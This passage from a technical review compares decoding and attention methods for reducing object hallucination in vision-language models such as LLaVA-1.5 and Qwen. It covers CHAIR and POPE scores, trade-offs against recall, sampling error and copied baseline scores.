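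| Liu, Zheng and Chen | PAI | Nucleus | 58.2 → 43.4 | – | – | Cap of 512 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | OPERA | Beam | 50.0 → 42.9 | – | – | – |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | VCD | Nucleus | 59.0 → 56.3 | – | – | – |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | PAI | Greedy | 49.8 → 29.8 | – | – | – |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | OPERA | Beam | 52.1 → 48.5 | 76.8 → 76.8 | 78.5 → 78.1 | Cap of 512 |
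| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | VCD | Nucleus (see below) | 56.0 → 55.4 | 72.2 → 73.7 | 73.4 → 75.6 | Cap of 512 |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | PAI | Greedy | 47.9 → 30.1 | 77.0 → 76.7 | 78.1 → 70.8 | Cap of 512 |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | VAR | Greedy | 47.9 → 25.3 | 77.0 → 76.9 | 78.1 → 69.2 | Cap of 512 |
| Shen and colleagues | OPERA | Beam, compared with greedy | 48.8 → 42.8 | – | 77.9 → 76.9 | Average 100 → 93 |
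| Shen and colleagues | VCD | Greedy | 48.8 → 52.8 | – | 77.9 → 78.6 | Average 100 → 102 |

The attention methods had a lower CHAIR-S than VCD in every test. Part of OPERA's lead comes from its decoding strategy. In the test by Liu, Zheng and Chen, OPERA scored 7.2 points lower than VCD, but its baseline, beam search, already scored 11.8 points lower than VCD's baseline, nucleus sampling. VCD improved on its baseline by 6.4 points, compared with 1.8 for OPERA.

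The comparisons with PAI are cleaner because both methods in each comparison use the same decoding strategy. PAI scored 21.8 to OPERA's 44.6 under beam search, and 43.4 to VCD's 51.8 under nucleus sampling. Liu, Zheng and Chen suggest that PAI gains less under sampling because the candidate words still include many false ones.

The decoding method behind the VCD row in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* is uncertain. The paper describes all the interventions as built on greedy decoding, but VCD's scores are much closer to those of nucleus sampling. If VCD did use greedy decoding, it raised CHAIR-S by 7.5 points.

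Shen and colleagues ran VCD with greedy decoding on nine models fine-tuned from the open models PaliGemma, Bunny and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. VCD had a higher CHAIR-S than plain greedy decoding on eight of the nine, even though they reported the best of three noise levels for each model. OPERA had a lower CHAIR-S than greedy decoding on all nine. They did not report results for plain beam search, which OPERA builds on, but in the other tests with long captions it was usually no better than greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5, so it probably doesn't explain OPERA's gain.

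They explain VCD's poor results by measuring how much each token in a caption depends on the image. For each token, they took the difference between its probability with the clean image and with a noisy one, then divided it by the larger of the two probabilities. They call a token image-invariant if the result is between −0.25 and 0.25. Most of the object words, both real and hallucinated, were image-invariant. VCD can do little about these words because noise hardly changes their probabilities.

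Caption length also affects the ranking. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* gives these CHAIR-S scores for LLaVA-1.5 at two lower caps:

| Cap | Greedy | OPERA | PAI | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 21.3 | 17.0 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| 128 tokens | 46.9 | 47.2 | 30.0 | 53.9 |

OPERA is slightly ahead of PAI on the short captions, but PAI is 17 points ahead on the longer ones. Raising the token limit further changes little, since most of LLaVA-1.5's captions end at around 100 tokens. PAI's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the second half of the caption, where hallucinated objects are more common.

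### How many real objects the attention methods lose

PAI and VAR hardly changed F1, but they reached it in a different way from greedy decoding, with higher precision and lower recall. The published precision and recall can be converted into approximate counts. For every 100 real objects in the photographs, the captions named the following:

| Decoding | Real objects named | False objects named |
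|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 78.1 | 24.9 |
| PAI | 70.8 | 13.8 |
| VAR | 69.2 | 10.7 |
| Beam search | 78.5 | 25.9 |
| OPERA | 78.1 | 25.3 |
| Nucleus sampling | 73.4 | 30.0 |
| VCD | 75.6 | 29.7 |

PAI removed about 11 false objects and lost about 7 real ones. That trade is worthwhile for someone who wants a reliable caption, but CHAIR-S alone doesn't show the loss. OPERA changed both counts very little. VCD's captions named about two more real objects than those from nucleus sampling and about as many false ones. This is an improvement, but it barely affects CHAIR-S.

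By these counts, about a quarter of the distinct objects named under greedy decoding were false, yet the CHAIR-I score was 13.6 percent. The difference is probably due to repetition, because CHAIR-I counts every mention and captions repeat real objects more often than false ones. If the captions mentioned each real object twice and each false one once, 78 real objects and 25 false ones would give a CHAIR-I of about 14 percent.

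The loss of recall may depend on the photographs or the settings. On AMBER, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that PAI reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination from 32.0 to 18.4 percent, while the share of annotated objects mentioned barely changed (51.0 to 50.7 percent). OPERA reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 35.5 percent with beam search to 28.3 percent, but the share of objects mentioned also fell, from 49.7 to 47.3 percent. VCD reduced hallucinations less, from 35.5 to 33.2 percent of captions, and mentioned slightly more objects.

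Liu, Zheng and Chen had GPT-4V rate 50 descriptions for accuracy and detail. PAI raised the accuracy rating for LLaVA-1.5 from 5.62 to 6.46 and the detail rating from 5.24 to 5.36. For Shikra, accuracy rose by 0.50 and detail fell by 0.20. On MMHal-Bench, PAI helped with questions about attributes and absent objects, but did not noticeably help with those about comparisons or spatial relations.

The method introduced in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* shows how quickly the exchange can turn bad. It uses a separate network to divide the photograph into regions by type of object, then measures how widely each head spreads its attention over those regions. The result, E, is 0 if all the attention on the image falls on one type of region and 1 if it is spread evenly. Each image token's attention score S becomes

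S + λEC

where C is the average absolute score of that token across the layer's heads. Heads with scattered attention therefore get the largest boost. At λ = 0.4, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 40.2 and a recall of 75.1 percent. At the default of 0.5, CHAIR-S was 24.2 and recall 68.2 percent. At 0.6 they were 2.6 and 37.8 percent, and at 0.7 CHAIR-S was a nearly perfect 1.4 because the model named only 9 percent of the objects.

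PAI's score also rises sharply when its strength, α, is set just below the default, which may be why its results vary so much between papers. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, its developers report a score of 24.8, but other teams report 29.8, 30.1 and 34.5, and Jana and colleagues report 44.3 with a shorter cap on output length. A small difference in software could have the same effect as a slightly lower α.

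### Which differences could be chance

With 500 captions and a CHAIR-S near 45 percent, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/500), or 2.2 points. The 95 percent margin is therefore about ±4.4 points for a single score and about ±6.2 points for the difference between two scores measured on separate sets of photographs.

The margin of error is usually smaller when both methods describe the same photographs, because both tend to make errors on the difficult ones. It then depends on how many photographs only one method gets wrong. Suppose method A has a false object in 225 of 500 captions and method B in 210, a difference of 3 points. If A alone is wrong on 45 photographs and B alone on 30, the margin is ±3.4 points, so the difference could still be chance. A table of CHAIR scores doesn't include these counts, so readers can't calculate the margin from it.

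By this standard, OPERA's 1.8-point gain in the test by Liu, Zheng and Chen means little, since it amounts to only nine captions. PAI's gains of 15 to 25 points are far too large to be chance. In the nine comparisons by Shen and colleagues, OPERA is ahead of VCD every time, though several of the gaps are small. The models are related, so these are not nine independent results, but such a consistent pattern would be surprising if the methods were equally good.

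*Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports a CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 of 20.4 ± 2.8 under greedy decoding and 17.5 ± 0.5 with OPERA. The 2.9-point difference is about as large as the spread of the greedy score.

Small differences can also wrongly suggest that a change did harm. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalising attention to visual sinks would improve HAVAE, their method for boosting attention to the image in selected heads. CHAIR-S rose from 18.2 to between 19.0 and 20.2, depending on the penalty, which they call a notable degradation. With 500 captions, the largest increase would be ten more captions with a hallucinated object. The result does show that the penalty brought no visible benefit, which fits the earlier finding that sinks pass on very little.

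### Copied scores

Sampling error is a bigger problem when researchers take some scores from other papers. Zohrabi and colleagues did this for most of the methods they compared with HaloProbe, after checking that the published results seemed consistent with their own baseline. In their table, OPERA has a CHAIR-S of 44.6 on LLaVA-1.5 and the beam-search baseline has 52.0, so OPERA appears to improve on beam search by 7.4 points. But the 44.6 comes from the OPERA paper, where beam search scored 48.8 and the improvement was only 4.2 points.

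For Shikra, the same practice makes OPERA look worse. Its published score of 36.2 is 8.0 points better than the new baseline of 44.2, but 14.2 points better than the original baseline of 50.4. Copying a published score can therefore overstate or understate a method's improvement, depending on which photographs and settings the new baseline used.

They did rerun PAI under greedy decoding, and it scored 34.5, nearly ten points worse than the published 24.8. This was a gain of 17.1 points over their baseline of 51.6, but it would have appeared to be 26.8 if they had copied the published PAI score too.

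In the comparison by Liu, Zheng and Chen, the beam-search scores for MiniGPT-4, with and without PAI, are identical to LLaVA-1.5's greedy scores on both CHAIR measures. The MiniGPT-4 scores are probably a copying error, so the table can't be used to compare PAI with OPERA on that model.

### Yes-or-no questions

On POPE, *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* reports an average accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 of 84.7 percent with greedy decoding, 86.0 with VCD, 87.1 with PAI and 87.6 with VAR. The two attention methods, PAI and VAR, still score highest. VCD made more errors than greedy decoding on captions, but it is more accurate on POPE, and it trails PAI by much less.

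*ClearSight* compares VCD in more detail with VAF, which raises attention to the image and lowers attention to the system prompt, using greedy decoding in all tests. Across nine question sets from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, VAF raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 2.0 points on average, while VCD lowered it by 0.1. The last column of this table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
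|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 88.2% | 81.5% | 5% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.5% | 81.8% | 5% |
| COCO, random | VAF | 89.8% | 86.2% | 7% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 76.3% | 89.3% | 37% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 75.2% | 89.9% | 38% |
| GQA, adversarial | VAF | 79.7% | 88.0% | 29% |

VAF made the model answer yes more often on the COCO questions, where it had been too cautious, and less often on the GQA questions, where it had said yes too readily. Adding the same constant to the model's preference for yes on every question could not produce both changes. This is better evidence than a gain on one split, though it doesn't rule out a shift toward yes or no that varies between collections of photographs.

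VAF's advantage did not carry over to captions. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 scored about 49 to 53 on CHAIR-S with VCD, OPERA or VAF, only slightly better than the unmodified model.

Attention methods also seem able to push a model towards answering yes. When Chen and colleagues tested HAVAE, they ran the boost from *Devils in Middle Layers* on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 as well. It reduced CHAIR-S from 41.6 to 29.0 with no loss of F1, but POPE accuracy fell from 82.6 to 71.4 percent. Judging by the POPE accuracy and F1 scores, the model said yes to more than half of the questions about absent objects, up from about 30 percent.

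The two rankings differ partly because leaving out doubtful objects can improve a caption's score, while POPE requires an answer about every object, so a shift towards yes or no matters more. OPERA and PAI also have no earlier generated text to act on when the model answers a POPE question. Liu, Zheng and Chen found that PAI helped more when they asked the questions in one continuous conversation, which gives the model a longer text to rely on.

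The best strength also depends on the task. HAVAE uses a boost of 0.1 for single POPE questions and 0.6 or 0.7 for captions. A method that uses its caption setting on POPE is at a disadvantage against one with a separate setting for each benchmark, which may partly explain why the middle-layer boost collapsed.

### Newer models

Newer models name fewer absent objects than LLaVA-1.5 does, which leaves less for any method to correct. In HaloProbe's tests with greedy decoding, 258 of 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions named at least one absent object (a CHAIR-S of 51.6), compared with 124 of 500 for Qwen3-VL (24.8).

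Two of the four tests also covered Qwen2-VL, and one covered InternVL2. The table gives CHAIR-S scores with and without each method, under the same decoding strategies as before.

| Model | Test | PAI | OPERA | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | 31.6 → 26.2 | 33.0 → 32.8 | 36.8 → 35.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Wang, Yang and colleagues | 31.4 → 24.7 | 30.8 → 28.0 | 33.3 → 32.1 |
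| InternVL2-8B | *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | 33.8 → 27.6 | 35.1 → 34.6 | 38.4 → 37.2 |

PAI still performs best, but its effect is smaller even in relative terms. It reduced the number of captions with errors by 37 to 40 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and by 17 to 21 percent in these models. The gains for VCD, and for OPERA in one of the two tests, are small enough to be due to chance.

For the next generation of models, most of the evidence comes from studies that test each family of methods separately. Bendre and colleagues found that VCD produced captions with more errors than greedy decoding did on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Hu and colleagues found that VCD performed slightly worse than nucleus sampling on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

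Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B reaches 88.4 percent accuracy on POPE's adversarial split with VCD and 88.5 percent with their own method, Attention Contrastive Decoding. But they report that 12.8 percent of VCD's POPE answers were malformed. If those answers were spread evenly over the splits, the scoring must have accepted some of them or left them out, because counting them all as wrong would limit accuracy to 87.2 percent. The 4-billion-parameter model produced no malformed answers on POPE.

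On the attention side, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, changed the model's weights instead of intervening at each step, so the model runs at its normal speed. They split the product of a head's query and key matrices, which determines its attention scores, into components ordered by strength. They then weakened the strongest components in the middle layers, on the theory that these carry general expectations about what occurs together.

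The study used 4,946 photographs, which reduces the margin of error for one score to about ±1.3 points. In Qwen2.5-VL, weakening three components lowered CHAIR-S from 31.4 to 28.6, while weakening three random components left it at 31.3, which shows that the choice of components matters. The effect was much smaller on InternVL3 (33.8 to 33.2) and Pixtral (34.1 to 33.8). The researchers tuned the settings on Qwen2.5-VL using CHAIR, so its larger gain may partly reflect that tuning. The method is not a decoding-time penalty, so its results are a poor guide to how PAI or OPERA would perform on the same models.

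### Choosing between finished pieces of text

HaloProbe's detector-guided search is an alternative to both families because it changes neither the attention nor the logits. Zohrabi and colleagues had it choose among five 20-token continuations at each stage. They compared it with beam search and with PAI, which they reran on the same photographs with the same number of beams.

| Model | Beam search, CHAIR-S | PAI, CHAIR-S | HaloProbe, CHAIR-S | Beam search, F1 | HaloProbe, F1 |
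|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| Shikra | 44.2 | 48.0 | 19.6 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 10.3 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8 | – | 15.6 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6 | – | 15.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

HaloProbe produced the fewest captions with errors on all five models, and F1 stayed the same or rose slightly. Unlike PAI's gains, these carried over well to the newer models. The results also show that a model can often produce an accurate continuation without any change to its computation, as long as that continuation is selected from the candidates. The classifier-based search described earlier gained little from choosing among three alternatives, probably because they were too similar. Sampling 20 tokens at a time seems to give more variety.

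However, HaloProbe has an advantage over PAI and OPERA because its detector was trained on CHAIR-labelled captions of 2,500 COCO photographs, and CHAIR also scores the final test. The test photographs were different, but the detector could still learn which of COCO's 80 object types a model tends to hallucinate and where in a caption hallucinated objects usually appear. It might do less well on other kinds of photographs or on objects outside the 80 types.

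Removing the detailed attention features from the detector also had little effect. The search's CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 25.2 to 26.4, a difference of only six captions, whereas removing position and repetition raised it to 29.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from generating several continuations and having a reasonable way to judge them. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of candidates.
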